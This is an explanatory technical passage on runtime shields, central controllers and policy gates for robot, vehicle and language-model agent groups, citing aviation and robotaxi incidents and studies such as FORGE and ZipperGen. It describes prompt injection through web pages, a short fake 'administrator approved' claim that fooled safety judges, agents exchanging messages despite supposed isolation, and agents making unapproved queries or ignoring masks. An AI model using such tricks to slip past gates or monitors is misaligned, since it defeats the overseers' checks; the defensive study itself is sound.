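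This argument fails if the model omits a possible outcome, but including extra outcomes does not break it. Designers who are unsure whether something can happen should therefore include it. They don't need to know how likely it is, because the calculation uses only the set of possible outcomes. A deterministic guarantee still holds if the model gives a skid a probability of 1% and the true figure is 20%, but it fails if the model gives the skid a probability of zero. A probabilistic shield is more sensitive to such errors, because its risk estimates depend on the probabilities.

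More cautious assumptions restrict the robots more, however. The two robots in the aisle need six free cells to stop from full speed on a dry floor and eight on a slippery one. A shield that always requires eight is safe on both floors, but keeps the robots two cells farther apart than necessary when the floor is dry. If the model also included complete brake failure, no state in which the robots are moving towards each other would be safe. Designers therefore have to leave some events out of the model, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

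A central controller can detect errors in its model more easily than an agent without communication can. It receives the whole state at every step, so it can compare what happened with what the model allowed. The first time a robot slides one cell too far, the controller can slow down all the others. An agent without communication can compare only its own observations with the model, and it can't warn the other agents.

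Repairs are also simpler with a central controller, because the designers replace only one shield. With separate masks, they have to update every agent, and all the agents must switch at the same moment, as they must when changing contracts.

### An agent that ignores its mask

The soundness theorem of Adalat and colleagues applies only while every agent stays within its mask. For example, under the contract "agent 2 always plays 0", train 1 relies on train 2 to wait. If train 2 enters too, the result is (1,1), even though train 1 kept to its mask.

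The theorem holds however the agents choose among their permitted actions, whether they choose at random, coordinate through a secret signal, or have learned to seek collisions together. Every combination of permitted actions is safe, so agents that stay within their masks can't cause a violation by colluding.

This protection depends on a program outside the learned policy that removes forbidden actions or replaces them before they take effect. If designers only train an agent to respect its mask, the agent may still choose a forbidden action in an unfamiliar situation. Even an enforced mask can fail if its program has a bug, the agent is using an outdated contract, an actuator sticks, or an attacker takes over the hardware.

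Cautious masks are less exposed to such failures because the trains collide only if both break their masks. The contract makes the valuable joint action (1,0) available by having train 1 rely on train 2's promise, and this reliance brings both the extra reward and the extra exposure.

An agent that breaks a promise may harm another agent rather than itself. In Pressure Plate, if a holder walks away after the runner has crossed, the door closes and the runner can't get back. The runner can do nothing about this, even if it notices at once.

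A central controller can prevent such failures if every command to the motors passes through it, because it replaces any unsafe action that an agent's policy proposes. If an agent can drive its own motors and ignore the controller's replies, the controller can only direct the other agents.

Even then, the controller has to learn of the danger in time. If train 2 announces that it will enter the section and ignores the order to wait, the controller can still keep train 1 out, because it receives the announcement before it replies to train 1. But if train 2 announces that it will wait and then enters, the controller may already have let train 1 in, and in that step it is as exposed as an agent relying on a promise.

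Designers can check whether the other agents can stay safe after one agent disobeys by treating the disobedient agent as part of the environment and solving the game again. The compliant agents then have to win against anything it might do. Their winning region is never larger than the original one, and it may contain few useful states. For example, in an aisle with no exits, a robot that never brakes eventually hits the robot at the other end, however far apart they start.

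An emergency switch makes containment easier. Suppose both robots are at speed 2 and the controller orders them to brake. If both obey, each covers one more cell and stops, so two free cells are enough. If one robot instead accelerates to speed 3 and the controller cuts its power after that step, it covers three cells, then brakes at the normal rate, covering two more and then one. The other robot still covers one, so together they need seven free cells. At this speed, the controller must therefore always keep five extra cells free in case a robot disobeys for a single step.

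Some decentralised designs also include a margin of this kind. In the Distributed Simplex Architecture, an agent allows for its neighbours' worst actions over one control period, but only while its advanced controller is in charge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove safety only for groups in which every agent runs the architecture. An agent can tolerate a neighbour's carelessness briefly, but it is not protected if the neighbour keeps driving at it.

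### When the central controller stops replying

A central controller can go down, a risk that agents using their own masks don't face. Agents under central control need the same kind of safe fallback for an outage as for a late reply, but it may have to last much longer. For example, a warehouse robot with enough room to brake can stop, and the others can go around it or wait.

A partial outage can be more dangerous than a complete one. Suppose the controller approves a move in which the blue agent goes left and the orange agent, directly to its right, follows. If the approval reaches orange but not blue, blue stays put and orange drives into it. Each agent's default action therefore has to be safe alongside whatever the still-connected agents are permitted to do.

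The shield must check every combination in which some agents carry out their part of an approved joint action $a$ and the others carry out their default actions $d_i$. With ten agents, each joint action has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such combinations. In this example, the shield would have to forbid orange from following blue so closely, the same restriction that the missing wall required.

An aircraft can't stop in the air. It can keep to its course, but if two aircraft are on crossing courses at the same height, this may make them collide. Two airliners that approach each other at 365 metres per second, as in the collision described below, get 11 kilometres closer during a 30-second outage. An aircraft therefore needs a fallback that can actively avoid others without help from the ground.

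Cars are somewhere in between, because they can stop but may block the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that slow responses in some cases added to the congestion.

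During a power outage in San Francisco, stopping was a good default for Waymo's cars only if they stopped in the right place. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze during rides, and that videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

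Waymo's cars drive themselves, so they were not under centralised runtime control in the full sense. But they shared a source of confirmation, and the power cut made many of them need it at the same time. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the centre can answer them at a lower rate $\mu$, the backlog after time $t$ is $(\lambda-\mu)t$, and a new request has to wait

$$\frac{(\lambda-\mu)t}{\mu}.$$

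Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 requests arrive every minute and the centre can answer 40. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to be answered. A centre with enough capacity for an ordinary day can therefore fail badly when one event affects the whole fleet. A deterministic guarantee would require enough capacity to handle requests from every agent at once.

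Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This moves some decisions from the centre to the cars, which should reduce the backlog but also makes safety depend more on each car's decisions. Waymo's account describes delays and congestion rather than collisions, so it is evidence that a shared centre can become a bottleneck, not that the cars became unsafe.

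### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

Aviation combines the two arrangements. Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, and if that fails, an onboard system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), tells pilots how to avoid a collision. On 1 July 2002, a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions to the crew of a Tupolev airliner near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

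TCAS needs no ground equipment. Each unit sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate their advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If this doesn't produce enough separation, TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

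The advisories are a pair of masks, {climb} × {descend}, that allow one aircraft only to climb and the other only to descend, so each aircraft's safety depends on the other crew's response. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the designers expected crews to react immediately, without first asking a controller. Crews should reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds.

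Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, controlled by a centre in Zurich. One controller was handling all of the centre's airspace while his colleague rested. He was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and, for most of the critical period, his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

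Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert 128 seconds before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through. The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller should have told the Tupolev's crew to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision, but he did so with 43 seconds left.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
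| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
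| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller did not know about the advisories, because aircraft did not yet send them to the ground automatically. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, because the captain was briefly alone at the controls and the radio frequency was busy.

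Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a company blog post, quotes the BFU as concluding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The altitudes suggest the controller's plan could have worked too. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed about that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The two aircraft would still have come closer than the rules allowed, because the controller's instruction was late. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, much as two trains can collide if they change contracts at different times.

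The rules did not settle which order the crew should follow. The BFU found the international and national regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. According to the FAA's analysis, the Boeing operator's manual was based on guidance that investigators considered clear.

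Any system that places a central controller over agents with their own masks could face the same problem. Let $C_i$ be the actions that the controller permits for agent $i$, and $L_i$ the actions that its onboard system permits. The agent can satisfy both if $C_i \cap L_i$ contains an action. For the Tupolev, the controller permitted only a descent and TCAS only a climb, so the intersection was empty. For such cases, the designers need a fixed order of priority that every agent applies in the same way.

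Aviation gives priority to the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that, according to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, TCAS advisories override everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that an advisory overrides a controller's instruction.

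This makes sense because the TCAS units coordinate with each other, whereas a controller may not know what the other aircraft is about to do. A priority rule still works only if crews comply and controllers know when to stop directing the aircraft. International rules already barred controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory, but the Boeing crew's report came too late and the Zurich controller didn't hear it.

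### Safe but stuck

A group of agents can satisfy every safety rule, with no collisions or broken promises, and still achieve nothing. In a deadlock, each agent waits for another, so none can proceed. In a livelock, the agents keep moving but make no progress.

A deadlock can occur when four cars reach a crossroads at the same time, one from each direction, and each has to let the car on its right go first. Every car waits for another, and all four can stay there forever without breaking a rule. A livelock can occur when two robots meet head-on in a two-lane aisle. Each changes lanes to let the other pass, so they are face to face again. If both follow the same fixed rule, they may repeat this indefinitely.

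The robots could toss coins to decide whether to change lanes. They get past each other if exactly one changes, which happens half the time. The chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is one in 1,024. They eventually get through with probability one, but they have no deterministic guarantee of progress because their coins could match every time.

A safety proof does not exclude these outcomes because it only shows that each step leads to another safe state. The agents may go round in circles within the winning region. Melcer and colleagues call a system "deadlock-free" if the agents always have at least one available action, but that action may be to stay where they are. (A mask can also become empty when an agent observes too little, but agents can get stuck even if this never happens.)

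The contracts of Adalat and colleagues allow endless waiting too. In Pressure Plate, for example, if all three agents stand still from the start, the runner never reaches a door and never loses its way back, so the rule holds forever. The agents' only reason to move is that they earn rewards for it.

Designers can treat some ways of getting stuck as safety violations. If two trains face each other on a single track and cannot reverse, the deadlock begins at a definite moment. The solver can label such states unsafe and keep the trains out of every situation that leads to them. Adalat and colleagues use this kind of rule in Flatland, their rail environment, by requiring that no train become deadlocked.

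A livelock has no such moment, because the agents could always get through at the next attempt. Designers can impose a deadline instead, such as "every train enters within 20 steps of arriving". A deadline is a safety property, but the model needs a counter for each train to track it. A counter from 0 to 20 has 21 values, so ten trains multiply the number of states by up to $21^{10}$, or about 17 trillion. The agents may also be unable to meet all the deadlines, and then no shield can enforce the rule.

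A central controller can detect that four cars are waiting for each other in a circle and send one of them first. Its shield does not do this by itself, because waiting is as safe as letting one car through, so the controller also needs a planner or a scheduling rule. The shield can even contribute to the deadlock if it keeps replacing a car's unsafe moves with an order to stay put. Agents that cannot communicate have to rely on rules fixed in advance, such as rotating priority, which work only for the conflicts that the designers anticipated.

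During the San Francisco power cut, for example, some robotaxis blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. To clear the gridlock, an operator might have to free particular cars first or move several together. According to the commentary, this may be difficult if the system, including its remote assistance, treats each car as independent.

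## Which guarantees carry over to groups of language-model agents?

Designers can model how robots and cars move. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a large language model for its next action and carries it out. Its actions are mostly messages to other agents and tool calls, such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. In a group, one agent might plan the work while others search for information, write code or check the results.

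### What changes without a model of the environment

To calculate a winning region, designers need a finite list of states and every possible outcome of each action. Nobody can write such a list for the internet or for a company's email. Tool calls also carry data, such as an amount or several paragraphs of text, so the number of different actions an agent might take is unlimited.

Designers can still place a program called a gate between the agents and their tools. It inspects each proposed call and allows, blocks or replaces it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes such a gate as a kind of shield. Like the traffic-light enforcers, it doesn't have to look ahead, because blocking a call can't break a rule that the agents have kept so far. This works only for rules about what the agents themselves do. Enforcing a rule that the outside world can break, such as "the server never overheats",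 would still require a model of the server.

The guarantee covers only what passes through the gate. An agent that can run its own code might open a network connection that the gate never inspects, and two agents might exchange notes through a shared folder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a security test. This is evidence that designers have to enforce isolation rather than assume it.

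A guarantee about which calls agents may make does not cover the effects of those calls. A gate can ensure that no agent asks the payment tool for more than 100 dollars, but more might still leave the account if the tool adds a fee, or retries after a lost connection and pays twice. To guarantee the effect, designers also need a guarantee about the tool, for example that it charges each approved amount at most once and adds nothing. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with the tool as one of the components. Such a guarantee is realistic for a payment tool, but not for a tool that runs any program an agent writes.

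Some designs predict a call's effects before carrying it out. The system in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed call on a copy of a simulated world and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. In the main example, an agent planning medical evacuation flights requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, mentions ammunition in the free-text part of the cargo list and orders the crossing. Each call is acceptable on its own, but together they would send ammunition into enemy territory under a medical emblem. To block the last call, the checking program has to keep a record of the marking, track the aircraft and read the text. In simulation, the agent reached a forbidden state in most missions without this check and in none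 with it. The tests involved only one agent, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on the accuracy of the simulated world.

### Two payments and one budget

Agents can also break a rule together when each makes a single harmless call. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of 100 dollars. One tries to buy a dataset for 60 dollars, and the other tries to buy computing time for 60 dollars. A gate that compares each payment separately with the budget allows both, so the agents spend 120 dollars.

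Checking the total spent so far isn't enough to prevent this. If both agents submit requests at the same moment, the gate may read a total of zero for both before it records either payment, and so approve both.

A central counter solves the problem. Let $L$ be the budget and $R$ the total that the controller has approved so far. When an agent asks to spend $v$, the controller checks whether

$$R + v \le L.$$

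If so, it adds $v$ to $R$ and then releases the payment. The check and the addition must form one indivisible step, so that no other request can come between them. In the example, agent 1's request raises $R$ from 0 to 60. Agent 2's request would raise it to 120, so the controller blocks it and can tell agent 2 that 40 dollars remain.

$R$ starts at zero and no approval can raise it above $L$. If the payment tool works as specified, the agents never spend more than $R$, so the budget holds on every execution, whatever the language models output. When a payment's outcome is unknown, for example after a lost connection, the controller must keep counting it in $R$ until the bank confirms that it failed. If the controller goes down, the agents can't buy anything, which is safe but may stop their work.

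Fixed local quotas solve the problem without a controller. The designers give each agent $i$ a quota $q_i$ such that

$$q_1 + \dots + q_n \le L,$$

and each agent's own gate keeps that agent's spending within its quota. The agents don't need to exchange any messages. However, with quotas of 50 dollars each, neither agent can make its purchase, although the budget would cover either one. With quotas of 60 and 40, agent 1 can make its purchase but agent 2 can't, even if agent 1 spends nothing.

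Like the separate speed limits for two robots, quotas form an action rectangle, and the loss grows quickly with the number of agents. If agents can spend any amount, the spending combinations within the budget have a volume of $L^n/n!$, while equal quotas cover a volume of $(L/n)^n$. The quotas therefore keep a share of

$$\frac{n!}{n^n}$$

of the safe combinations. This is half for two agents, as it was for the robots, but 22% for three and about 0.04% for ten. The practical loss may be much smaller, because agents that usually spend far less than their quotas rarely reach them.

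Agents that can exchange messages could also transfer unused quota. Agent 1 lowers its own quota by 10 dollars before it sends agent 2 a message worth 10 dollars, so the quotas plus the amounts in transit never exceed $L$. If the message is lost, 10 dollars of the budget go unused, but the limit holds. If it arrives twice, agent 2 must recognise the duplicate, or the total could exceed $L$.

Some language-model agents can start new agents to help them. Each new agent's spending quota has to come out of its creator's, because the total would soon exceed the budget if every new agent received a fresh 50 dollars.

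### What a gate can and cannot enforce

A useful gate must never let the agents complete a bad prefix, and it must not interfere as long as they follow the rule. Ray proves that a gate can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can determine, from the calls so far, whether the next one would complete a bad prefix. The theorem assumes that the gate has correct information about every fact the rule refers to.

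Spending caps pass this test. One of Ray's examples limits the total that an agent may transfer to each recipient per day. To enforce this limit, the gate needs a counter for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't change. The rule "after the user withdraws permission, send nothing more" passes too, because the gate only has to store whether the user has withdrawn permission.

A gate that must decide on each call immediately cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it blocks a payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to send the confirmation. If it allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't take the money back. A monitor that can delay actions could hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. Designers can often require the confirmation before the payment instead, which is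 a safety property.

Ray's theorem concerns a single sequence of calls. A central gate can apply it to a group by putting all the agents' requests into one sequence, as the spending counter does. Separate gates each receive only part of that sequence, so someone first has to split the rule between them.

Designers may also want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since one that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray gives an algorithm that checks this when the rules' counters only go up, as in spending caps and rate limits, and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. If the rules can use two counters that also go down and can test them for zero, no algorithm works in every case, though a gate can still enforce the rules.

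Rules that depend on meaning are the hardest to enforce. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved address", the gate has to recognise personal data, and it usually relies on another language model for this. The guarantee is then probabilistic at best, even though the rest of the gate is deterministic. If that model misses 1% of violations and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempted violations gets through.

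Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious ones. A statistical method set each judge's threshold for blocking so that its expected miss rate would stay below a target. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed about 1% of the malicious requests but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. With a target of 5%, the method's thresholds made every judge block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because the method used only 18 of the malicious requests to set the threshold, and with 18 examples it can't guarantee an expected miss rate below 1/19, or about 5.3%, however good the judge is.

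Attackers can also target the judge. In that test, a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Rules about amounts, recipients and the order of calls don't have this weakness, because a program can check them without interpreting text.

### Tracing influence from one agent to another

A tool call can be dangerous because of what influenced it. Suppose a research agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a summary to a writing agent. The writing agent, which has also read a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the company. A gate that checks only the writing agent's history won't find the web page, because the research agent read it.

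Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a central gate called FORGE that tracks such influence across agents. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Designers write the rules in Datalog, a language of if-then rules whose evaluation always ends on a finite set of facts. One rule carries suspicion along the arrows:

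$$\text{Tainted}(e) \leftarrow \text{DependsOn}(e,e') \wedge \text{Tainted}(e').$$

Untrusted input is tainted, and so is any event that depends on a tainted event. A similar pair of rules tracks confidential data. A final rule denies any external email that is both tainted and confidential. In the example, the taint passes from the web page to the summary and then to the email, while the confidential label passes from the file to the email. FORGE therefore blocks the email before the writing agent can send it.

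FORGE can't determine which parts of the input a language model used, so it assumes that each output depends on every message in that input. As with extra outcomes in a shield's model, extra arrows in the graph only make the gate stricter, whereas a missing arrow could let a forbidden call through. The guarantee requires that every relevant call passes through the gate, that the graph correctly records everything the rules refer to, and that the rules themselves are right. FORGE can use a language model to translate rules from ordinary English, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct.

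This is centralised runtime control, although several copies of the state exist. A central service holds the graph in memory, saves it to permanent storage and sends numbered updates to a pool of workers, each of which has its own copy of the graph. Before deciding on a call, a worker waits until its copy includes every event the call may depend on.

That wait is long enough to enforce rules about influence, but not a shared budget. If two agents have not communicated, neither agent's payment depends on the other's, so a worker could approve agent 2's payment before agent 1's appears in the worker's copy of the graph. To enforce the budget, the designers would have to add a shared counter that each worker updates in one indivisible step.

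The table compares agents with and without FORGE in several settings that Palumbo and colleagues tested. The figures for AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, come from agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

| Test | Agents | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed correctly | Average time |
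|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | One | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6–11.1 s |
| MALADE, drug safety | Several | 40 → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| AgentDojo | One | 14.1% → 0.2% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |
| τ²-bench, airline | One | Not reported | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| τ²-bench, retail | One | Not reported | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |

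MALADE is the only one of these tests with several agents. Its agents look for links between drugs and medical conditions, and need a supervisor's approval before they query a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they again tried 40 times, but the gate blocked each attempt and returned an instruction to register first. They then registered and retried, which accounts for most of the 13% increase in time. All runs gave the correct answer, but they covered only three medical questions. The rule also concerns each agent's own approval, so this test provides little evidence about influence that passes from one agent to another.

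The guarantee did not cover the 0.2% of attacks that still succeeded in AgentDojo. These attacks changed what the agent wrote in its final answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. The benchmark's own score for these runs is 0.9% because it also counts some attempts that FORGE blocked.

The gate reduced task success in AgentDojo by 21 percentage points when its rules checked whether the user had asked for the action and where the action's target came from. Under these rules, agents could still do some of their work after reading an untrusted page. A stricter set of rules, which blocked important calls after an agent had read anything untrusted, reduced task success by 50 points, to 33.2%.

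Delay matters less for language-model agents than for vehicles, because they can usually wait for a decision without causing harm. The wait is also short. With 32 agents running at once, it was typically 0.72 milliseconds, while a customer-service conversation took about a minute. Most of the extra time in the table probably comes from agents revising their plans after a refusal rather than from the check itself.

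### When blocking a call helps an agent finish its task

In the airline tasks, FORGE raised task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the same benchmark with simpler gates and found a larger effect. Both studies tested one agent with a simulated customer, so neither shows what happens when several agents share the work.

The airline's booking tools carry out any correctly written request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. An agent can cancel a ticket that the customer isn't allowed to cancel, and the tool reports no error. In 78% of failed runs, the agent left the booking database in the wrong state without any error from the tools. Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a short program that checks a proposed change against one rule, such as whether the fare allows a cancellation. When a gate blocks a change, the agent receives the reason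 and can try something else.

For GPT-4o mini, a small older model, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs and different random seeds. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The five-point rise on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. Similarly, almost all of FORGE's improvement on the airline tasks came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which it blocked at least one call.

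The cancellation gate accounted for almost all of the improvement. All 161 of its blocks were correct, compared with only 5% of another gate's. The gates made little difference in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

These gates do not provide a full deterministic guarantee because they let a call through if the gate itself crashes. This helps tasks succeed despite crashes, but it could also let a forbidden call through. A deterministic guarantee would require the gate to block any call it cannot check.

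### Programs that cannot deadlock

Agents can also coordinate without a central gate if they follow a common workflow. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, which takes one program describing the whole group's work and splits it into a local program for each agent. Message sequence charts are diagrams in which each agent is a vertical line and each message is an arrow from one line to another.

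In one example, a planner decides whether its plan needs a review. If it does, a reviewer sends comments to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator, which writes a summary. The reviewer and the executor may work at the same time.

If the orchestrator handled messages as they arrived and the executor finished before the reviewer, the orchestrator might write its summary without the reviewer's comments. The executor's result doesn't show whether a review is still under way, so the orchestrator needs the planner's decision.

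ZipperGen handles this by naming one agent as the owner of every decision. To split the workflow, it applies a few fixed rules:

1. A message from agent A to agent B becomes a "send" in A's program and a "receive" in B's.
2. A tool call or a call to the language model goes only into the program of the agent that makes it.
3. A decision stays in its owner's program. The owner tells every other agent involved in any of its possible outcomes which one it chose.
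4. Those agents wait for this message and then follow the same branch.

In the example, the planner sends its decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. The executor doesn't need it because its work is the same in both cases. If a review is coming, the orchestrator now waits for the comments before it reads the result. A loop works the same way, with its owner announcing each time whether the agents should repeat it.

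Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs produce exactly the executions that the original workflow allows, apart from the added messages. They also prove that every partial execution can continue to a complete one, so the agents never all get stuck waiting for messages that no one will send. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified these results.

The method avoids the steep growth of central synthesis because it never lists the possible states. For $n$ agents and a workflow with $|P|$ constructs, the local programs contain at most

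$$n|P| + 2(n-1)|P|$$

constructs in total. Ten agents and a workflow of 50 constructs need at most 1,400. A language model can even write the workflow while the system is running. If the workflow is correctly formed, the same guarantee applies.

A workflow can also enforce an order that matters for safety. If the workflow requires a human to approve a payment before an agent makes it, the local programs preserve that order, provided the agent can reach the payment tool only through its local program.

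The guarantee doesn't cover what the language models write or whether the group succeeds at its task. It also doesn't rule out livelock, so agents that discuss a diagnosis until they agree may go on forever unless the workflow limits the number of rounds. The guarantee also assumes that messages arrive in order and that every call to a tool or language model returns a result. If one call never returns, the agents that depend on it may wait forever.

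### Judging only what an agent can know

An agent making a decision in such a workflow may not know about recent events elsewhere. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions that an agent can evaluate from the information that has reached it so far.

In the main example, a test agent and a security agent check a change to a program, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge if the tests have passed, the security check is clear, both results concern the current version, and it knows of no later problem. Suppose the committer receives a passing test result, but a further test then fails and the message about it is still on its way when the committer decides. The committer doesn't know about the failure, so its condition is true and it merges the change. A central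 log that recorded the failure immediately would have blocked the merge.

The logic makes this precise. An event $f$ is in the causal past of event $e$ if it is $e$ itself or if a chain of local steps and messages leads from $f$ to $e$, written $f \preceq e$. The most recent event of agent $B$ that can count at $e$ is

$$\text{last}_B(e) = \max\{f \in E_B : f \preceq e\},$$

where $E_B$ is the set of agent $B$'s events, in the order in which they happened. A condition can refer to this event and to what happened to agent $B$ before it. In the example, the failed test comes after the latest test event in the committer's causal past, so it has no effect on the condition.

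Each agent tracks the information available to it by counting how many events of every other agent are in its causal past. It attaches these counts to every message, along with the latest facts that the conditions need. The receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig proves that an agent's program for checking a condition always gives the same answer as the condition's definition. The answer is therefore correct about the agent's causal past, but not necessarily about the current state of the world.

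In the code-review example, this tracking took less than 0.08 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Messages get longer in larger groups because each one carries information about every agent. With a test condition of fixed size, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

To rule out merging after a failed test, the designers would have to change the workflow. For example, the committer could ask the test agent for a final result, and the test agent could give one and then run no more tests on that version until the merge is complete. The committer would have to wait for a reply, but no test could fail between the result and the merge.

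The shared budget needs the same kind of change. If agent 1 has spent 60 dollars and agent 2 hasn't heard about it, the condition "the payments I know of, plus mine, are within the budget" allows agent 2 to spend 60 dollars too. A workflow can prevent this by having agent 1 buy first and then tell agent 2 how much is left. Agent 2 can't decide until that message arrives, so agent 1's payment is always in agent 2's causal past.
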